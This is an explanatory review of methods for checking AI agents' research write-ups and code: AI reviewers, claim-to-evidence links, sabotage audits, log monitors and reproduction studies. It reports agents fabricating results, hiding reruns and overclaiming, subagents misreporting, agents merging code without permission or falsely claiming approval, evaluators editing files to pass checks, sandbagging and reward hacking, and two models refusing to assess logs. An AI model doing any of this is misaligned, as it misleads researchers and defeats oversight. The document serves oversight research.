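Zhang and colleagues first scored all 117 papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 they estimated for an average human submission to ICLR in 2025. The three agents that wrote the papers then reviewed all of them with access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code's papers, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex's and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code's.

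It is tempting to credit the whole drop to the artifacts, but the reviewers changed as well.

| Reviewer | Codex's papers | Claude Code's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Codex, with artifacts | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Code, with artifacts | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Kimi Code, with artifacts | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code saw the artifacts and still gave every group of papers a higher average score than the Stanford reviewer did. A fairer test of how the artifacts affect scores would have the same reviewer score each paper twice, once with the artifacts and once without.

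Better evidence that the manuscript-only scores were misleading comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers. It scored the papers ICLR had accepted only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while the gap in the human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points. The Stanford reviewer also recommended accepting 52% of the rejected papers. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, a reviewer that barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones can't show that an agent's papers are as good as human ones.

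For example, the Stanford reviewer, which saw only the manuscript, gave a Kimi Code paper on privacy 5.3, almost the human average. All three agents, which could also see the artifacts, gave it zero, a score their guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. The Stanford reviewer rewarded plausible framing and candid-sounding negative results, but couldn't check whether the experiments had taken place.

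Reviewers with access to the artifacts may still not use them well. Under the guidelines, the reviewing agents had to compare every number in a paper's tables with the results file and reject any paper whose numbers didn't match. Yet they gave the compiler paper that claimed 87 programs an average score of 5.33, one of the highest in the study. Reviewers could give only even scores, and a score of 4 or less meant rejection, so at least one of the three must have given the paper 6 or more despite the mismatch.

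The authors' own inspection is more reliable on this point, because a number either matches the results file or doesn't. But the two inspectors worked together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently, and they had read the AI reviews first. Whether an experiment is underpowered is also partly a matter of opinion. The inspectors deliberately left novelty to the AI reviewers. Most importantly, comparing a paper only with its output files can miss serious errors. A silent metric bug would put the same wrong score in both, and Kimi Code's invented image-classifier results would also pass. The inspectors caught those invented results by reading the code that wrote the files.

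### Checking a paper against its repository automatically

Inspecting 117 papers by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that looks for disagreements between an agent's report and its repository (the folder of code and data behind it).

ReAgent first turns the report into a list of claims. It records each claim's dataset, metric, settings, reported result and location in the text. It then searches the repository for the code that should support the claim and checks whether that code does what the report describes. If a claim depends on a result, ReAgent also writes instructions for testing it and runs the experiment. It may repair a file path or install missing software, but may not change the method. The final verdict separates results that failed to match from those it couldn't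 test.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They had to exclude 92 of the 188 repositories, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. By reading the code, they found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the remaining 96 (29%). The most common type, with 10 cases, was a method that worked differently from its description. Another 7 cases involved test data or answers leaking into training or tuning.

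ReAgent was compared with Codex, a general coding agent, and with an adapted version of an earlier auditing tool. All three used GPT-5.4. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Checker | Faulty repositories caught, of 28 | Sound repositories wrongly flagged, of 68 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| Earlier auditing tool | 28 | 66 | 30% |

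The earlier tool caught every faulty repository only because it flagged 94 of the 96. Codex did no better than chance, since 29% of randomly selected repositories would also have been faulty. ReAgent is clearly better, and a team could reasonably use it to decide which papers to inspect first. But about two in five of its flags are false, and it missed 5 faulty repositories.

ReAgent's real recall may be lower. To build the list of 28, three Claude models proposed possible problems and three of the authors verified them. The authors also rechecked the repositories where the models had found nothing, but any inconsistency that both they and the models missed would not count against ReAgent. All the repositories came from a single system.

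The study also shows that a report can misdescribe the code even when its results reproduce. The reported results held up in 33 repositories when the experiments were rerun, but 8 of those had an inconsistency between the report and the code. ReAgent caught 7 of these 8 by reading the code. One report in the study attributes better estimates of a treatment's effect to a particular statistical technique, while the code uses a different one. Someone who reran such code could get the published number and never learn that the explanation for it was wrong.

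### Overclaiming with accurate numbers

A write-up can match its artifacts and still claim too much. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to give their research questions to an agent and grade its work as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

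Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented data. However, its subagents, copies that the main agent gave tasks to, misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five errors before the final draft.

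In the tabular-data project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had raised nearly the same objection, that failures with six hand-designed statistics don't rule out an advantage.

The agents usually responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues count this as a failure, since a good researcher would have designed a better experiment. A narrower claim is an improvement for a reader who only wants the paper to match the evidence, but too many caveats can hide the result. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found it so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

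Two clean papers are too few to show whether Opus 4.8 is more faithful than Opus 4.6 was in ResearchArena. If 31% of Opus 4.8's papers still contained a mismatch, both papers would be clean almost half the time. The instruction to double-check subagents may also have mattered more than the newer model. A further run on the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also reported a negative result honestly, and its experiments were also too small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but their objections were specific enough for other experts to check.

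The research group Epoch AI found more misleading write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

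Both write-ups implied success. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length as if they were new, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on.

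Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes this kind of overclaiming hard to catch. Each reported score could appear in an output file and each described method could exist in the code, so a checker would have to notice what was missing from the text.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, got better results on the same test, but their write-ups were still misleading about how they got them. Both models had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique. It had searched the code for the technique's name, but its write-up didn't mention where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried the technique, gave up after several poor results, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable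 5 in frontier AI research, so that model's poor score may understate its ability, but the limit would not explain why its write-up left out most of the reruns.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

An agent could make its write-up much easier to check by attaching a link to every factual claim as it writes. The link for a number would give the output file, the value's position in it, the command that produced the value and the code version. The link for a method would give the lines of code that implement it. The agent that ran the experiment already has this information, whereas ReAgent has to reconstruct it afterwards and makes many mistakes.

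For the deception probe, some of the links might look like this:

| Claim in the write-up | Evidence to link | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "The AUROC was 0.91" | The score file, and the command that wrote it | The two numbers match, and the code computes the score from stored answers |
| "We tested 500 held-out transcripts" | The log that lists each transcript | The log contains 500 different entries, none of them in the training set |
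| "We averaged over five seeds" | Five output files | The files come from five separate runs |
| "The probe detects deception in deployed models" | No experiment tested this | The author narrows or deletes the claim |

A program can do most of the checking in the first three rows. It can also insert numbers into the text directly from the output files, so that a rerun updates the text, and it could check the README whenever the code changes. A person would then have more time to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for claims like the one in the last row.

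Nobody seems to have tested whether such links reduce errors in agents' papers. ResearchArena suggests that tidy storage is not enough, since its guidelines already called for a separate folder for each experiment's code, results and logs. The links have to be compulsory, and someone other than the agent has to run the check.

The links from claims to evidence also have to go past the output file to the script that produced it. Kimi Code's invented benchmark figures would match the output file, but a reader who checked the script would see that they had been typed in. The logs, like the timestamp on a preregistered plan, should come from a system that the agent can't edit.

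Links cover only the claims an agent chooses to make, so they would not have exposed Sol's unreported reruns. The write-up also needs the full list of runs from those logs. A reader who sees 40 training runs in the list and only 3 in the paper will want to know about the other 37.

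## Code review by people and by AI reviewers

When a write-up links each claim to the code behind it, a reader knows where to look, but someone still has to read that code and decide whether it matches the claim.

### What ordinary review leaves out

A software reviewer asks whether a change works and whether other people can maintain it. METR (2025) reviewed agents' code in this way, judging whether a project could accept each change without much extra work. It looked for missing or incorrect core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. Research code could have none of these problems and still produce the wrong evidence, because none of them concerns whether the code tests what the paper claims.

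*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for auditing agent evaluations, rejected a comparison between the guarded and unguarded arms of an experiment. The unguarded arm offered whole bundles of room features at a price, while the guarded arm offered a base option with add-ons. Both arms ran, but any difference between them could have come from the menus instead of the guard. The system's verdicts matched a manual audit in all five cases that people had labelled, which is encouraging but a very small test.

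A reviewer of research code has to check that the code computes what the claim needs, which passing tests can't establish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who sees a short list of changes and passing tests but may still not know whether another run would give the same result, whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk.

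### Reviewing the probe code

Suppose an agent adds a function to the deception-probe project and writes that a monitor using the probe "would catch 60% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones". The held-out test set contains 100 deceptive transcripts and 200 honest ones.

The reviewer writes down what the claim requires before opening the code. Anyone who runs a monitor has to set its threshold before the transcripts arrive, so the threshold has to come from data other than the test set. Both percentages have to come from the test set.

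Next the reviewer reads the change. The function sets its threshold at the second-highest score among the 200 honest test transcripts, so it flags exactly two of them, or 1%. It also flags 60 of the 100 deceptive ones. The arithmetic is correct, and it would support a claim about the best trade-off this probe can achieve on this dataset. It doesn't support a claim about how the probe would perform as a monitor, because nobody running a monitor would have the test scores in advance.

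According to the agent's summary, all tests pass. The reviewer runs the two tests that cover this function and records their names and the code version. One compares the output with a small example worked out by hand, and the other checks that the output is between 0 and 1. Both pass, but neither checks where the threshold came from.

Then the reviewer tries boundary cases, such as a set in which every transcript has the same score. These scores can't distinguish honest transcripts from deceptive ones, yet the function reports that it catches 100% of deceptive transcripts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The function flags every score at or above the threshold, which here includes all the honest transcripts, so the actual false-positive rate is 100%, but the function never recalculates it. A milder version of this error occurs whenever several transcripts tie at the threshold.

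The reviewer reports each discrepancy with the line of code, what the claim requires the code to do, what the code does instead, and how much the result changes. With a threshold set on separate honest transcripts, the probe catches 66 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 6 of the 200 honest ones, so the write-up should give a detection rate of 66% and a false positive rate of 3%. The reviewer leaves the correction to the author, because if the reviewer wrote it, nobody would have reviewed the new code.

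Two agents can divide the work in the same way. In *The Monday Morning Agent*, Ismay and Smith (2026) had one agent analyse a common claim about football and another check its evidence, numbers, wording and scope. The checker caught errors that changed the meaning of a result even though the counts were correct.

Agents can also make the reviewer's job easier by building tools before the review starts. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits audited a new virtual machine that had almost no developer tools. The firm spent six months having agents build some, including a decompiler and a formal model of the machine. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. An alignment team probably can't spend six months preparing for one review, but an agent could quickly build a viewer that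 shows each transcript beside its label and score.

### A fresh reviewer

Asking an agent to check its own code doesn't seem to help much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts, and told some of them to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Those agents cheated in 56.3% of runs, compared with 55.6% for agents without the instruction.

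An agent that has misread a task will probably misread it again when it reviews its own work, because its earlier reasoning is still in its context. A fresh reviewer starts a new session without that reasoning, but reading the author's explanation can lead it to the same mistake. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) discusses an Anthropic report on incidents in which Claude wrongly reasoned that its environment was simulated. An AI monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it read this reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

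Withholding the author's reasoning from a reviewer can also hide useful evidence. METR (2025) found that monitors needed the reasoning to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. It made little difference for detecting reward hacking, or gaming a score, which tends to leave signs in the code. A reviewer could therefore first reach a verdict from the code and results, then read the author's reasoning and record whether the verdict changes.

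A fresh context doesn't make the reviewer fully independent. If the author and the reviewer are copies of one model, as they may be at Anthropic, they have the same training and may misunderstand the same metric. They may also load the same instruction file, including any false rules in it. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, which has agents write economics papers, divides reviewing among 11 models from seven providers, and no model evaluates its own work. This removes the most obvious dependence, though models from different companies can still miss the same errors.

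A reviewer agent also uses computing power that might be more useful elsewhere. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested ten techniques on equal budgets. Generating several versions and keeping the one that a ranking program ranked highest did at least as well as a reviewer agent in 13 or more of 16 comparisons. But those comparisons measured qualities such as complexity and security. If every version sets the probe's threshold on the test data, choosing among them won't correct the resulting claim.

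### How well people find faults

People miss a lot even when they know something may be wrong. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher ran ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion, with 33 deliberate faults in total. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, each on one version and with up to 90 minutes of active work. They had the code, the results, a log of the work and two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI agents and run as many experiments as they liked.

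| Auditor | AUROC for telling sabotaged from honest work | Faults fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The human auditors' AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. Nobody identified 16 of the 33 faults, even partially. The AI models scored higher even though they couldn't run experiments, but the sample is small enough that their lead could also be due to chance.

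An auditor who found one fault could still miss others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major fault, but none noticed two other major ones. Auditors also noticed different things, so merging two people's findings raised the average score from 22% to 34%, with half credit for partial answers. Merging all the human audits of each version raised it to 47%. These gains assume that someone can pick out the correct findings, but auditors often had little confidence in those and listed them alongside wrong ones.

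This was a harder test than most reviewers face, because an expert who already knew the honest result had tried to hide the sabotage. But the auditors knew that about half the projects were sabotaged, which should have made them more suspicious than usual. People probably catch more than 17% of honest mistakes in research code, but we can't tell from this experiment how many more.

### Planted errors in economics papers

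AI reviewers have done much better at finding errors that researchers planted in economics papers. Between January and April 2026, Project APE generated 1,000 policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of measures such as taxes, subsidies and laws. That was too many to check by hand, so in *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested whether AI could do it.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first wrote a taxonomy called CRED, short for Classification of Research Errors and Defects. It covers errors that a checker can establish from the evidence. For example, a paper might report that a particular kind of regression on census data found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each part of that claim is either true or false, and a good checker should test every part. They don't regard the taxonomy as complete, and expect to revise it as doctors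 revise the classification of diseases.

The main test uses papers with one planted error each. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 99%.

The lowest price of checking at 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the price at 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations built mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially good value.

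The 99% figure doesn't measure false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge whether a checker's findings were real errors, but that checker was an older configuration, Codex 5.5. A team that adopted the newest checker would therefore know its recall but not what share of its flags were real errors. The checkers' own confidence scores don't solve this, since they are too unreliable to use for deciding which papers don't need human review.

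Recall also falls when a paper contains several errors, as AI-written papers often do. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that in an assessment of 135 papers by nine AI agents, only 21 were free of integrity defects. If the defects were randomly distributed, the papers would average nearly two each. If a checker's recall fell to 85% in papers with three errors, and it caught each error independently, it would catch all three in only 61% of those papers.

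Unlike natural errors, the planted ones all belong to types that the taxonomy already lists, so a checker's score doesn't reflect whether it can notice new kinds of error. Policy evaluations are also far more alike than alignment experiments are.

GPT-5.6 Sol's performance varied widely between settings. It caught 99% of single planted errors in economics papers but fully identified only 27% of the faults in the sabotaged safety experiments. The tests differed in several ways. The safety projects contained almost three faults on average, all hidden by an expert, and a fault counted as fully identified only if the diagnosis was precise enough to fix it. For an alignment team, the 99% is therefore better read as what a checker can do with a familiar kind of paper and a good list of errors.

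### False alarms from agents' logs

A reviewer can also read the agent's log, which may show deleted tests or abandoned runs that the final code does not. AI reviewers catch most misbehaviour in such logs, but they raise many false alarms.

The evidence comes mainly from MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent logs that METR released in October 2025. People had reviewed 2,690 of them. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs.

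The sandbagging result is weaker than the reward-hacking result. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it told a model to underperform and then removed mentions of that instruction from the model's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious. The reward-hacking cases were real, but the collection has only 103 of them.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Reviewing 5,000 such flags at ten minutes each would take one person about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks. Ten minutes is optimistic, since a single log can run to millions of tokens.

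A stricter threshold would reduce the load but miss more cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the monitors it tested. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. False alarms matter less for an estimate because a researcher can correct for them:

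true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If a monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.8% of logs, the true rate is (6.8% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 2%. This calculation doesn't require checking which flags are correct, as long as the monitor's error rates are the same on the new logs as on the logs used to measure them.

A narrower question can produce fewer false alarms. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a checker that tests, among other things, whether an agent's answer appears in any output from its code or in anything it read. To test the checker, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs it had already cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 cases in which nothing in the run supported the answer, and only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced the answer. The researchers also checked by hand all 63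 flags it raised on two models and confirmed every one.

Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge who reads one log at a time will miss failures that are visible only across several logs. For example, if an agent repeats a training run in 20 separate sessions and reports only the best result, each session may look like an honest experiment.

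### Review rules in practice

METR relied on AI reviewers when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

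At Inspect Evals, people review AI-written code before and after the automated review. The checklist includes whether an evaluation measures what its name implies, which is close to the question that ordinary software review leaves out. These rules are sensible, but the sabotage experiment suggests that a person's approval is only modest evidence that the code is right, especially if the person had less than 90 minutes to review it.

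Projects also need a way to enforce review when an agent ignores the rules. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in about 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged changes without permission or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved them. If each session independently had a 2% chance of severe evasion, a project with 50 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one case.

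The approval should therefore come from the reviewer's own account, and the system should refuse to merge code without that approval. Jarmak distinguishes this kind of gate from advisory review, in which code can still run after a recorded rejection. The approval should also include the version of the code that the reviewer read. If the agent changes the threshold function after the review and then produces the final scores, the approval does not cover the code that produced them.

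## Rerunning and replicating AI-written experiments

Besides reviewing an agent's code, a team can repeat the experiment. The errors this reveals depend on how much changes between the two attempts.

### Rerun, reproduction and replication

A rerun executes the same code again. A reproduction rebuilds the result from its written description, and a replication tests the claim on new data or models. Researchers use these words inconsistently. *From Reproduction to Replication*, for example, calls running existing code "reproduction" and rewriting it "replication".

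If the deception probe's labelling script misreads "Clearly deceptive", a rerun repeats the bug and gives the same score. A rerun would catch simpler problems, such as a number that came from an older version of the code or one that the agent made up.

If someone rebuilds the experiment from the write-up, the new script might label 240 transcripts as deceptive, while the agent's script labeled 150. Comparing the two sets of labels would soon reveal the bug. But the rebuilt probe could still rely on a shortcut in the data, such as an instruction to lie that appears in every deceptive transcript. Only a replication on transcripts without that instruction would show that the probe doesn't detect deception.

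| Error | Rerun | Reproduction | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported number that the code doesn't produce | Reveals it | Usually reveals it | Rarely reveals it, since new data changes the number anyway |
| Silent metric bug | Repeats it | Often reveals it, unless both scripts share a misunderstanding | Reveals it only if the scoring code is also new |
| Unjustified convention | Repeats it | Reveals it if the write-up left it out | May reveal it if the choice suited only the original data |
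| Gamed score | Repeats it | Usually repeats it | Reveals it if the new data lacks the shortcut |

None of the three exposes a fabricated reference.

The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* gives another reason to reproduce a result without the original code. If nobody can, the paper may not explain what produced the result.

Whoever repeats an experiment should decide in advance how close the two results must be to count as a match. A fixed margin can mislead when samples are small. If a probe truly catches 60% of deceptive transcripts, its measured rate on 100 new ones will fall outside 57% to 63% nearly half the time.

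### Thirty interpretability projects

*The Story is Not the Science* combines elements of all three kinds of repetition in MechEvalAgent, a group of evaluator agents built on Claude Code. The team tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to repeat a published finding, such as how GPT-2 identifies the recipient of an object in a sentence. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by human researchers, including one on editing the facts stored in a model.

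Each project included a plan, code, data, a code walkthrough, and a report. The evaluators answered up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each project, with separate agents handling different parts of the checklist.

| Part | What the evaluators do | What an item might require |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compare the plan, code, results and report | The conclusions match the results, and the main results come with error bars or a statistical test |
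| Reproducibility | Run the code, then redo the experiment in a new session | The code computes what it should, and the new results are within 5% of the originals |
| Generalisability | Try the finding on a new model and new data, and any new method on a similar task | The finding or method works in at least one new example |

The agent that redoes the experiment can't see the report, because it might copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. It does see the original code, so it could copy a bug, which makes the exercise something between a rerun and a reproduction. Another agent then compares the two sets of results and looks for material from outside the project. The exercise was independent enough to reveal that the acronym project had used only 20 examples and hadn't reported it.

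More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item.

| | Agent, published finding | Agent, open question | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that passed the item on error bars or significance | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| MechEvalAgent's agreement with a human expert | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
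| Expert's time per project | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The agents' overall pass rates were only slightly lower than the human researchers', but none of their 20 projects properly reported the uncertainty in its main results. All the generalisability failures were in human projects, which the study attributes partly to demonstration code that works only with particular model architectures.

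A project fails if it fails a single item, so the 90% figure sounds worse than it is. A project with an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten reproducibility items would have an 89% chance of failing at least one. Some failures were minor, such as duplicated code, and many of the agents' errors were crashes that they fixed a few lines later. Others were serious. One human project, on removing concepts from a model, had no code for its probe analysis or its tests against attacks, although the paper reports results for both.

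### How far to trust the evaluator

Three human experts, one expert per project, went through the same checklist and found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%) and raised 51 more, mostly about reproducibility and generalisability, which take people longest to check. It usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human's. One of the issues that only the experts caught was in a project on multilingual instructions, where an agent had presented a score from a single translation task as if it covered the whole experiment.

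MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts, above 80%, is weak evidence of quality because most items pass. If each of the experts' 87 issues is one failed item out of roughly 600, a program that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent's 77% recall on those issues is more informative. It also reported 51 issues that the experts had not. If the experts were right about their 87, its precision was between 57% (if none of the 51 was real) and 100% (if all of them were).

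The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the extra issues were real. But all three experts were authors of the study, and nobody else checked their judgements. Each project also had only one expert, so the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

The team then tested an evaluator that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. The evaluators' agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Neither could confirm that the results were real, and both marked far too many items as failed, so a persuasive write-up doesn't seem to have misled them.

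MechEvalAgent judged each project three times and failed an item if any run failed it. This rule makes false alarms more likely. If each run independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the item would fail 14% of the time under this rule, but less than 1% of the time under a majority vote. When the team tried majority voting, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%, but 80% of the projects still failed the item on statistical uncertainty.

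In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it sometimes ran only certain functions or silently changed the copy. An evaluator that repairs code before testing it will report that broken code works. The team responded by strictly limiting file access and using version control to look for unintended changes. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), a post on an earlier version, lists how to evaluate the evaluators as an open problem.

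### Agreement with a published finding

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that an agent repeating a published finding can be scored too high or too low when the score is based on whether it reaches the same explanation as the original.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the circuits from six published analyses and had to explain what each component does. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The agent designed its own experiments, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. The score gave the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts,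 which the simpler system couldn't do.

Sometimes the problem was in the published explanation. One paper had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word or part of a word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent may therefore lose marks for correctly rejecting the label.

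An agent can also reach the published answer without doing the research. When asked directly, Claude recited the circuit for indirect objects without running any experiments, including the positions and functions of individual heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it. This wasn't visible in the agent's work, because the agent didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers. For less familiar circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible explanation, since only a few kinds of explanation are common in the field.

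To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × real results + α × scrambled results

An agent working purely from memory would score equally well at every value of α. The scores fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the results. At lower values the scores barely fell, so the agent may have detected the pattern despite the noise, or it may have remembered the answer.

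This makes it hard to interpret the ten MechEvalAgent projects in which agents repeated published work, because one of them covers the indirect-object circuit. In that project, the agent claimed strong support despite a circuit performance of −4.2%. *The Story is Not the Science* suggests that memory of the original paper may cause errors like this.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely affect the model.

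Each attention head has one set of weights that determines which positions it reads from and another that determines what information it passes on. The test swaps one set at a time between two heads and measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token predictions. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes. Haklay and colleagues measured this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples.

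They then checked whether the agent had grouped similar heads together. Let *a* be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and *b* its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly distinct, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

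| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Even the experts' groups score no higher than 0.21, so either the published categories overlap or the distance is a rough measure of function. In four of the five circuits, runs with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

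An agent could still do well on this test by remembering the correct groups, but remembering incorrect ones wouldn't help. A bigger weakness is that the test ignores how the agent describes each group. An agent that put all the heads that copy names together but described them as punctuation heads would score the same as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

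### How often agents reproduce papers

Agents are now good at rerunning code that already works, but much worse at rebuilding a result without that code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it selected the experiment that needed the least computing to support the main claim, then fixed the expected result and a computing limit before any agent started.

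| What the original authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Rerun the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

Across all the papers and agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The average attempt took nearly five hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor, and cost $12.21, or $66 per confirmed success. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so computing power wasn't usually the obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In nine attempts, the agent repeated a number it had found in the authors' files.

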